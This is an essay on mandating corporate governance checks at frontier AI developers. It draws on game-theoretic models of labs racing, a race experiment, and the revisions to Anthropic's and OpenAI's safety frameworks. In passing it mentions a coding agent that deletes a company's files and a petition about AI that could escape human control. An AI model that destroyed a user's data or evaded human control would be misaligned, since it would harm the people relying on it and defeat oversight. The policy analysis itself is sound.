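# Mandating governance requirements for frontier AI developers by regulation

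## What a governance requirement is, and how it differs from other rules on AI companies

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Building such a model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies doing so at five to ten. Some of these models' abilities may be dangerous, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so developers test for them before a release. When a test finds a dangerous ability, someone inside the company has to decide what to do about it.

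Corporate governance determines who that person is and whether anyone else can object. Some AI companies have voluntarily set up checks on their leaders. The law could require every frontier developer to have such checks, as financial regulators already require of banks.

### Who decides, and who can object

The chief executive and a few senior managers usually decide whether to train or release a model. The board of directors above them sets strategy, is legally responsible for overseeing risk, and can replace the executives. Its oversight is limited because directors from outside the company work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, since the executives know more than the board that oversees them.

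Much of ordinary corporate governance exists to narrow that gap. Independent directors have no management job to protect. A board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's risks, gives risk a regular place on the agenda. A chief risk officer measures and reports risk, ideally with direct access to the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows from older industries the rule that this officer should not also decide whether to go ahead. Senior managers make that decision and own the risk if they proceed. The chief risk officer advises and challenges them, because a person doing both jobs would tend to put deadlines ahead of concerns about risk.

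Internal audit is a separate function, carried out by a permanent team that is independent of management and reports to the board on whether the company's risk management works. In Schuett's division of labor, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. At an AI developer, the auditors might check whether the people who ran the safety tests also wanted to ship the model. They might also sit in when managers discuss a pause, because a pause is expensive and the managers therefore have a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

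Schuett acknowledges that audits can delay a release by weeks or months, that managers find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. In the 2024 revision of the paper, Schuett found no sign in public documents that any frontier developer had an internal audit team, a board risk committee or a chief risk officer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, still saw little evidence that outside reviewers, who mostly tested models, were examining how developers govern themselves.

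A governance check is an arrangement inside a company that lets someone other than its chief executive or founder question, delay or stop a decision. These checks vary in strength. A chief risk officer who objects may only slow a decision down, and an auditor may only embarrass the person who made it. The strongest check is a veto, under which a release cannot go ahead without the consent of a particular person or body.

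Anthropic has a voluntary governance check. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, can elect and remove some of the directors. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorized the trust to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These newer powers come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a voluntary framework and had issued in nine versions by July 2026. A company can take back powers it grants in its own policy. A governance requirement removes that freedom by making a governance check a legal duty.

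### Four kinds of rule and one failed test

Suppose a developer tests a new model shortly before release and finds that it gives a novice real help toward a biological weapon, well past the limit the company had set. A competitor is about to release a similar model. The developer's legal obligations depend on the kind of law that applies.

Under a safety standard, whether the release is legal depends on the model. If the model exceeds the standard's limit on such help, the release is illegal until the developer fixes the problem, whatever the chief executive or the board thinks. The difficulty is that the government must first choose the right test and the right limit.

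A disclosure duty would make the developer report the result to the public or to an agency, but the company could still release the model. California's SB 53 relies on such duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, large developers must publish a yearly framework that covers, among other things, their governance structures. A duty to describe governance doesn't require a company to have any, so a company with few checks can comply by describing those few. Real statutes mix the types, though. According to the bill digest that CalMatters reproduces, the developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework, so it has to put the framework into practice as well as disclose it.

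Under a liability rule, the company may release the model, but it must pay for harm that follows if it failed to take reasonable care. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have created such a duty for harms involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue. The failed test would presumably have been key evidence in such a suit. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

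A governance requirement would make the developer send the test result to someone who does not need the release to happen. The chief risk officer might have to report it to the board, or the risk committee might have to consider it and record a decision. If the law grants a veto, the person who holds it could block the release. Otherwise, the requirement would not prevent the release, and a committee that discussed a bad test result and then approved the release would have fully complied.

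That is the obvious weakness of the approach, so the case for it has to rest on other advantages. One is that the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which test matters. Another is that governance requirements can address dangers that no rule about models would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal governance mechanism meant to prevent such things. The last of these would break the law only if the law required the mechanism.

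### Making a company manage its own risks

Governance requirements belong to a wider family of rules that Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) was among the first to analyze as a general strategy. The paper sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Technology rules prescribe the equipment or method, while performance rules set the result and leave the method open. Management-based regulation, the family that includes governance requirements, applies earlier, at the planning stage. It requires the company to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and keep records, usually with oversight from inspectors or outside auditors.

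Food safety offers a clear example of a governance requirement. Inspectors in American meat plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Rules the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require each plant to list the hazards at every step of its process, identify the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading falls outside the limit. The government does not choose the limits, but it can later find the plant's plan inadequate.

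Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when companies are too varied, or their technology too changeable, for one technical rule to fit, and the harm is also hard for the government to measure. If the harm were easy to measure, a performance rule would be simpler. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They accept that a standard braking test may suit a car with AI-assisted brakes, but argue that a general-purpose model has too many uses for any uniform test to cover.

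Governance requirements suit frontier developers well, but not perfectly. The developers' risks are hard to measure, and their methods change from year to year. But there are only a handful of them, so variety between companies is a weaker reason for governance requirements here than it was for the more than 25,000 facilities under the federal chemical-accident rule. The small number also makes it feasible to review every plan in advance, which would be impractical with thousands of sites.

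Whether a company needs legal pressure depends on its incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a small model. In it, C is the cost of planning and M is the company's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The company learns M only after planning, so beforehand it relies on an expectation, E(M).

- If E(M) − C is positive and M turns out positive, the company plans and acts unprompted. No law is necessary.
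- If E(M) − C is negative but M would turn out positive, the law need only force the company to plan. Massachusetts took this route with toxic chemicals, requiring plans without requiring anyone to follow them, and about 80 percent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.
- If E(M) − C is positive and M turns out negative, the company studies the problem and then balks at the cost of the remedy. The law has to compel the remedy.
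- If both are negative, the law has to compel both. The authors think this is probably the most common case.

Requiring companies to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. If a company has a 10 percent chance of finding, through planning, a change that saves it $1 million, planning is worth $100,000 to it. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning reveals a fix that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the company install at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning then falls to minus $100,000, and the company is better off not planning. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly warn that if an AI statute applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A law that requires developers to act on safety test results therefore has to require the tests too.

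The record in other industries is mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food rules took effect, but they warn that such results are never guaranteed. Enforcement in the early years was poor. The Food and Drug Administration, which ran a parallel program for seafood, visited each fish processor once a year. In about half the visits, the production line it had picked was not running, so the inspector read paperwork instead. Coglianese and Lazer report that most processors' plans still did not comply after three years. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant who could tell whether the plant was following its plan but lacked the training to judge whether the plan was any good. An AI regulator without technical staff would have the same problem with developers' plans.

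A governance requirement is narrower than management-based regulation in general, because it concerns whether anyone inside the company has the standing to object. Under management-based regulation, the owner of a meat plant can write the hazard plan, supervise it and sign the records without giving anyone else in the plant that standing. A law can require both a risk plan and an officer who answers to the board for it. If it required only the plan, a developer could have an excellent one and no one able to hold its chief executive to it.

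### From disclosure to constant inspection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, place governance requirements in the middle of a long range of possible requirements. They mainly argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies above a certain size, such as those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research, rather than to particular models. They leave open what such a law should require, listing possibilities without endorsing them and noting that they may disagree with each other.

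The lightest governance requirement Ball and Ramakrishnan describe is disclosure of a company's riskiest activities, including safety testing and the use of new models inside the company. They say that some kind of meaningful transparency is warranted. A stricter requirement is to adopt written protocols for managing new kinds of risk. The law might go further and prescribe how the company is organized, so that the protocols are put into practice. For example, it might require a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent safety auditors whom the company must engage before an especially risky decision. The strictest option is supervision like that of nuclear power plants, with a license for each site, continuous inspection, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators.

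Any of these duties can be loose or exact. A statute might require "effective independent oversight of risk", or it might specify a committee of three outside directors that meets every month. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, under close supervision, and adding detail as regulators learn. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. This advice assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them. The choice matters a good deal for governance checks, because a company can satisfy a vague rule with almost any committee and an exact rule with a committee that never objects to anything.

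### What "only if" claims

Governance checks may slow a company down or cost it money, so a company that keeps them may fall behind one that does not. The competition argument is that this pressure leads companies to abandon voluntary checks, so checks at frontier developers can last only if the law imposes them on every such developer. In the model above, this would mean that competition turns the gain from keeping a check into a loss.

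The "only if" in this claim means that law is necessary. Voluntary checks that survived for years under real competitive pressure and still changed decisions would refute it. Binding rules can also come from bodies other than legislatures. Campos and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. However, an exchange has no power over a company that stays private.

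A separate claim is that law is sufficient, meaning that checks will restrain a company's leaders once a statute requires them. A company that had every required committee and still made a reckless decision would be evidence against this claim. Even if law is necessary for checks to last, those checks might not restrain anyone.

The most modest claim is that checks last longer, or restrain leaders more often, when the law requires them. This could be true even if some voluntary checks survive and some required ones fail. Testing it means comparing companies under a legal duty with similar companies that have none. A legislator might reasonably vote for a governance requirement on this ground alone, but it would not show that checks work only if the law requires them.

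## The argument that checks need a rule binding every developer

The competition argument has five premises:

1. Governance checks cost a developer speed or money.
2. Rivals without such checks gain as a result.
3. The loss pushes the developer to weaken its checks or give them up.
4. No developer can bind its rivals to keep theirs.
5. A law can bind them all.

If all five premises are true, a law could preserve checks that competition would otherwise destroy. The premises do not show that only a law could do so, because liability, insurance and customers might outweigh the pressure in the third premise.

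### Who makes the argument

The most prominent version of this argument comes from the people who run the labs. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models. He warned that competition for profit could set off a "race to the bottom" that would worsen the damage AI does. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that warning but rejects most of Amodei's proposed remedies.

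The leaders of three rival labs endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Axios' *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns an AI lab, wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier," and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In July, more than 1,200 people at frontier labs, many of them from these three companies, had already signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to escape human control, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported.

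*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists three steps in Amodei's plan. First, companies would take in outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step comes closest to a governance check. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and so can at least question what the company does. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

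So Amodei does not think every safeguard has to wait for a law. The statements were also about the speed of development and contained little about committees or risk officers, but the reasoning still applies, because a check that can delay a release is one way to slow development.

### Two labs and one check

Game theorists have formally modeled AI races since at least the 2010s. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) summarizes the models' common finding that being first can be so valuable that each competitor benefits from unsafe development, even though it makes a disaster more likely.

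In a simple example, two labs earn 50 each, and a governance check costs each lab 2. A lab that drops its check moves faster and takes 10 from its rival, but it also makes an accident more likely, which costs each lab 8 in expected harm (the harm's size multiplied by its probability). The careful lab suffers too because an accident at one company can discredit the whole industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls such an accident an "AI Three Mile Island," after the American nuclear accident of 1979.

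| | Lab B keeps its check | Lab B drops its check |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps its check** | A has 48, B has 48 | A has 30, B has 52 |
| **Lab A drops its check** | A has 52, B has 30 | A has 34, B has 34 |

If both labs keep the check, each has 50 − 2 = 48. If only one drops it, that lab has 50 + 10 − 8 = 52, and the other has 50 − 2 − 10 − 8 = 30. If both drop it, the business they take from each other cancels out and each suffers both harms, so each has 50 − 8 − 8 = 34.

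If the other lab keeps its check, a lab gets 52 by dropping its own and 48 by keeping it. If the other lab drops its check, those figures are 34 and 30. Each lab therefore gains 4 by dropping its check in either case, so both do and end with 34, although both would prefer the 48 they would get by keeping their checks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. An expected penalty above 4 for dropping the check would reverse each lab's choice, and if both labs then complied, neither would incur the penalty.

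More generally, let *s* be the business a lab takes from its rival by dropping the check, *c* the cost it saves, and *h* the expected harm that it bears itself. A lab drops its check when

*s* + *c* > *h*.

In the example, a lab would drop the check because 10 + 2 is greater than 8. The condition leaves out harm to the rival and to the public because the lab does not bear it. Even if the check cost nothing, a lab would still drop it, since 10 is greater than 8.

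The labs have a reason to want a rule only if they lose when both drop their checks. If both drop them, each suffers 2*h* in harm and saves *c*, so in the example each has a net loss of 16 − 2 = 14. If *c* were greater than 2*h*, both labs would be better off without checks, and any demand for a rule would have to come from the public.

### What checks cost and what rivals gain

The first premise is not obviously true, because an auditor who stops one disastrous release could save a company far more than the audit costs. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Associated Press that AI companies might come to define success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. If they did, a good safety record would win them business.

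But a developer would keep a profitable check without any law. The competition argument is about checks that sometimes stop a release the company would have profited from, and Schuett accepts that internal audits can delay a release by weeks or months. Competition should therefore weaken some checks more than others. A developer could keep a committee that meets every quarter and never objects, however strong the competition, because the committee costs almost nothing.

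As for the second premise, a short delay may do a lab little harm in a market where labs overtake one another every few months. A rival that rushes may also make mistakes and lose customers to the more careful company. But Trout describes an existential race for market share that distorts how AI companies spend their research money. He adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that competitors benefit from the results, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the return.

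The sums at stake are also enormous. Amodei put them at "literally trillions of dollars per year" in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the argument depends on how much business a lab loses by keeping one particular check, which is very hard to observe. If *s* were 5 instead of 10, a lab in the example would keep its check, since 5 + 2 is less than 8.

### Whether the loss makes companies give up their checks

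A company's leaders can choose to bear a loss. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, OpenAI delayed raising a very large sum for safety. Karpf points out that Amodei, despite his concern, had not delayed Anthropic's share offering.

Even if every leader were willing to make sacrifices, competition could still remove checks from the frontier by driving out the companies that have them. In the example, the lab that keeps its check while its rival drops it has 30 to spend on its next model, and the rival has 52. After a few rounds the careful lab may no longer be at the frontier, and its check would then apply to a company whose decisions matter less.

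In a paper released in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in such a race. They paired strangers online, and each played a company racing the other for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 units by choosing Unsafe and 1 by choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the amounts were 2 and 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

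The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict their decisions. Players in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent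 of its members were South African, against 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the difference may not be due to risk alone.

The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the main regressions, which were exploratory, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by roughly 1.8 to 2.4 (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.86). In the preregistered statistical model, it multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 (a coefficient of 0.28), and the effect just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

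The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one of the two full models (p = 0.048). In the other, it cut them by about a fifth, which could easily be chance (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed no such pattern and were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

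The experiment provides only limited evidence about companies. It gives some support to the idea that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is part of the third premise. It cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every player had a rival and the prize never changed. Testing that would have required a comparison group who developed the technology without a rival. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many other people.

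The players had a few pounds at stake and about 20 minutes to spend, and they could change course by clicking a different button. A company has lawyers, investors and a reputation, and it has to dismantle a governance check deliberately, often in public. Companies may therefore abandon their checks more slowly than the players abandoned the Safe choice. Companies' actual record with their own checks is better evidence than any game.

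### Whether rivals can restrain one another

Companies often sign binding agreements with each other, so the fourth premise needs some defense. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists agreements that frontier labs might make, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and pausing together if a model crosses a safety threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to human-level AI first.

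The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs even where their fears are unfounded. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators what kinds of safety cooperation they would permit. The obstacle seems smaller for governance checks than for pauses, because an agreement that each lab will keep a board risk committee does not directly limit what anyone produces.

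Labs might not need a contract at all if they can retaliate. The example above treats the check as a single decision, but real labs face the decision again and again. Suppose each lab keeps its check for as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has dropped it. A lab that cheats gains 4 in the first period, with 52 instead of 48. In every later period it loses 14, with 34 instead of 48. If the lab values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, cheating pays only when

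4 > 14*d* / (1 − *d*),

which means when *d* is below 4/18, or about 0.22. A lab that cared about the next period even a quarter as much as the present one would keep its check, without any law.

This is a serious objection, but it depends on each lab noticing what the other does. Labs can see each other's product launches, but not whether a rival's risk committee has stopped asking hard questions. If the rival took three periods to notice, the lab would need a *d* of at least 0.61 to stay honest. Retaliation also fails if a lab believes that winning now would end the race, because it then expects no later periods in which it could be punished. A lab might believe this if it expected its AI to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. Disclosure duties and embedded evaluators could make retaliation more effective by making cheating visible, though neither would help with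 a lab that expects to win outright.

David Sacks thinks the labs need no help from the government. He chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026. On September 12 he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote in the post that Berkowitz quotes, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that suit them.

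*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes more of the post. Sacks argued that because the two companies are the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to "agree not to build it." He said they should stop pretending that this requires suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the public mood "a panic."

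Sacks is right that any lab may legally slow down tomorrow. This is compatible with the competition argument, which is that a lab slowing down alone ends up worse off, as the lab in the example does when it ends with 30 instead of 48. Sacks's point about labs acting together is stronger, because four leaders who have all said that they want to go slower have some of the mutual assurance that the two labs in the example lack. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. If the labs did slow down together, and kept it up while a rival was gaining on them, that would be evidence against the fourth premise. Public endorsements of an essay are not yet such evidence, since they commit nobody to a particular limit and can be withdrawn without penalty.

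### Whether a law could bind them

Legislatures might never pass such a law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that, two days after the labs' statements, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Amodei argued more generally in his January essay that AI is "such a glittering prize" that any restraint on it will be hard to impose. The money that tempts companies to drop their checks can also tempt governments not to require them. Still, the fifth premise is about what a law could do if passed, and California has shown that legislatures can pass laws on frontier developers.

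Sacks objects instead that regulation would do more harm than good. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted his warning against "a DMV for AI," meaning the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He expected long queues of models awaiting approval and a disadvantage for the United States in competing with China. In response, the article quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic does, though it acknowledged that California's law has made this less true. The complaint about queues applies to a government agency that approves each model. A law requiring a chief risk officer would not create such a queue, although the officer might cause other delays.

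A more damaging problem is that a lab could have a committee that never objects. The lab could then move as fast as before, so it would gain nearly all the benefit of dropping the check while appearing to obey the law.

To deter a lab that stands to gain 4 from a violation, the fine multiplied by the probability of detection has to exceed 4. The fine must therefore exceed 8 if a regulator catches half of all violations, 40 if it catches one in ten, and 80 if it catches one in twenty, which is more than either lab earns. An obedient committee is much harder to detect than a missing one, so the fifth premise is much more reliable about whether checks exist than about how good they are. Regulators can raise the chance of detection by reading minutes and interviewing staff instead of looking only at organization charts.

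Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors and proposes METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for the role. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. That seems too strong, since an evaluator who can publish its findings may embarrass a company into changing course. In the example, though, the company would have to lose more than 4 from the embarrassment.

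### Liability, insurance and customers

A developer drops a check when *s* + *c* > *h*, so anything that raises *h* or lowers *s* far enough will preserve the check just as well as a governance requirement would.

Liability raises *h* by making a company pay for harm to other people. If a lab expected to pay victims another 5 after dropping its check, it would be 1 worse off for dropping it. Sacks favors liability, and the European Union is moving toward it. Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims of a defect do not have to prove that the maker was careless.

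Liability deters a company from dropping a check only if the company can pay for the harm. Suppose that dropping the check gains the company 4 but creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs outsiders 1,000. The expected harm is 10, which should outweigh the gain. But a company that has only 50 can lose no more than 50, so it expects to pay 0.5 and still comes out 3.5 ahead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

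Insurance could fill this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full 1,000 would charge a lab without the check about 10 more, so the lab would lose 6 by dropping the check. The insurer might also inspect the lab or refuse to cover it unless it had a proper risk committee. But no lab would choose to buy this policy, because it would pay 10 to cover a loss of which it would otherwise bear only 0.5.

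Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, likewise concludes that insurance will not do this job by default. He proposes that the law require it for a few major developers, for catastrophic risks only, and preferably from a single specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. He worries partly that competing insurers may underprice risk to win customers, which would recreate the labs' race among their insurers. He would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer it alone owns, since the risk would then stay within the company. This remedy still depends on a law, but the law would require insurance and let the insurer choose the governance checks.

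Customers could preserve checks without any law. If enough of them refused to buy from a lab that had dropped its check, the business it gained would fall from 10 to below 6, and dropping the check would no longer benefit the lab. This is most plausible for harms that fall on the customers themselves, such as a coding agent that deletes a company's files. Trout finds that market pressure already does much to prevent accidents of this kind, but far less to prevent catastrophes that harm people outside the transaction. A buyer has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a biological weapon, and cannot easily tell whether a lab's risk committee is effective.

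Non-legal remedies could therefore work, and so could laws other than a governance requirement. These alternatives are more convincing for small, frequent harms than for rare disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible.

### A lab outside the rule

The competition argument supports a rule that binds every developer. If the law covered the two labs in the example but not a third, which has no check, the third lab would take 10 from each covered lab and expose each to 8 in expected harm.

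An expected penalty above 4 still keeps the covered labs' checks in place. The outsider takes the same amount and does the same harm whatever those labs do, so each would still gain only 4 by dropping its check. But each covered lab now has 50 − 2 − 10 − 8 = 30, down from 48. If the outsider also started with 50, it now has 50 + 20 − 8 = 62.

So checks can survive under a rule that misses a developer, although the argument claims the rule must bind them all. But the covered labs lose heavily by keeping their checks, and the public still faces the risk of an accident at the third lab, which is outside the rule. That lab might be foreign, or domestic but too small to meet the law's coverage threshold. Either way, the covered labs would have good reason to lobby for repeal or move somewhere the law does not reach. The penalty might also have to rise. If a covered lab could win back 5 of the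 10 it had lost to the outsider by dropping its check, its gain from dropping the check would grow from 4 to 9, and a penalty of 5 would no longer deter it.

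## What has happened to voluntary checks at AI companies

If competition weakens voluntary checks, the effects should be visible at the companies that set them up. Much of the public evidence comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on which risks they test for and what they do when they find them. Anthropic issued its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and publishes a list of changes with each revision, so its retreats are easier to trace than its rivals'.

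### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of protections against misuse and theft. Models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level, and if the abilities arrived before the protections, the company had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

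Anthropic loosened smaller commitments first. In October 2024 it lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. On May 14, 2025 it decided that its third safety level would not require protecting models against theft by sophisticated insiders, and it first put that level into effect that month.

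The change list in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives technical reasons for all three changes: testing every three months had left too little time to improve the tests, the promise about the next level had added needless complexity, and the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. The timing of the third change is awkward because a company that struggles to meet a standard may be tempted to narrow it, though a company may also study a standard most closely just before applying it. None of the three changes is good evidence about competition.

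The much larger change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic separated the steps it would take whatever its rivals did from the steps it thought the whole industry should take, and said it could not commit on its own to the industry-wide steps. It also dropped its general promise to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant revision so far.

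Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" for its decision to weaken its own rule. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is close to the competition argument. However, Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it was responding to a loss it expected.

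In the post that accompanied the change, Anthropic also said that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped. Anthropic had managed the third level alone and at reasonable cost, but some of the protections at higher levels might be impossible for a single company. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible."

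These reasons explain why pauses might have been frequent or long, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause. A developer without rivals would lose revenue while waiting for better security, but it would stay at the frontier. A long wait is so dangerous for Anthropic because it has rivals, so competition is probably part of the explanation even if the other reasons are sincere.

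People disagree about how firm Anthropic's promise was. In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite says that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version replies that Anthropic's staff had never described the commitment as conditional, and that the written policy read as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open admission to a silent breach later.

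Either account weakens the case for relying on voluntary promises. Anthropic either withdrew an unconditional promise partly because of its rivals, or withdrew a conditional one after foreseeing from the start that its rivals might make it do so.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic's promise to pause was a rule about models and not a governance check, because it did not by itself give anyone the authority to object. The company still has a Responsible Scaling Officer with that authority, who must approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy also added Risk Reports, in which the company must explain every three to six months why the benefits of its models justify their risks.

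The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a report when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

Even so, the officer's position is weaker than before. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a model could cite a rule that required a pause. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the trust, and it doesn't need the trust's consent.

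### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the general promise with narrower ones that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them could delay a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with models at that threshold can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard where the cost is comparable, though this would not necessarily involve a delay.

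None of these promises requires a company to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless rival, the situation the competition argument is about. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover.

The promise to match careful competitors resembles the retaliation strategy in the two-lab example and has the same weakness, because Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

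In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The clause is direct evidence that OpenAI thought a rival's conduct could justify weaker safeguards, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has weakened any.

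Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of 12 developers and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards collectively. Suppose each company may release a model that adds a tenth to the risk already on the market. After eight such releases, the risk has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though each company can truthfully call its own contribution small.

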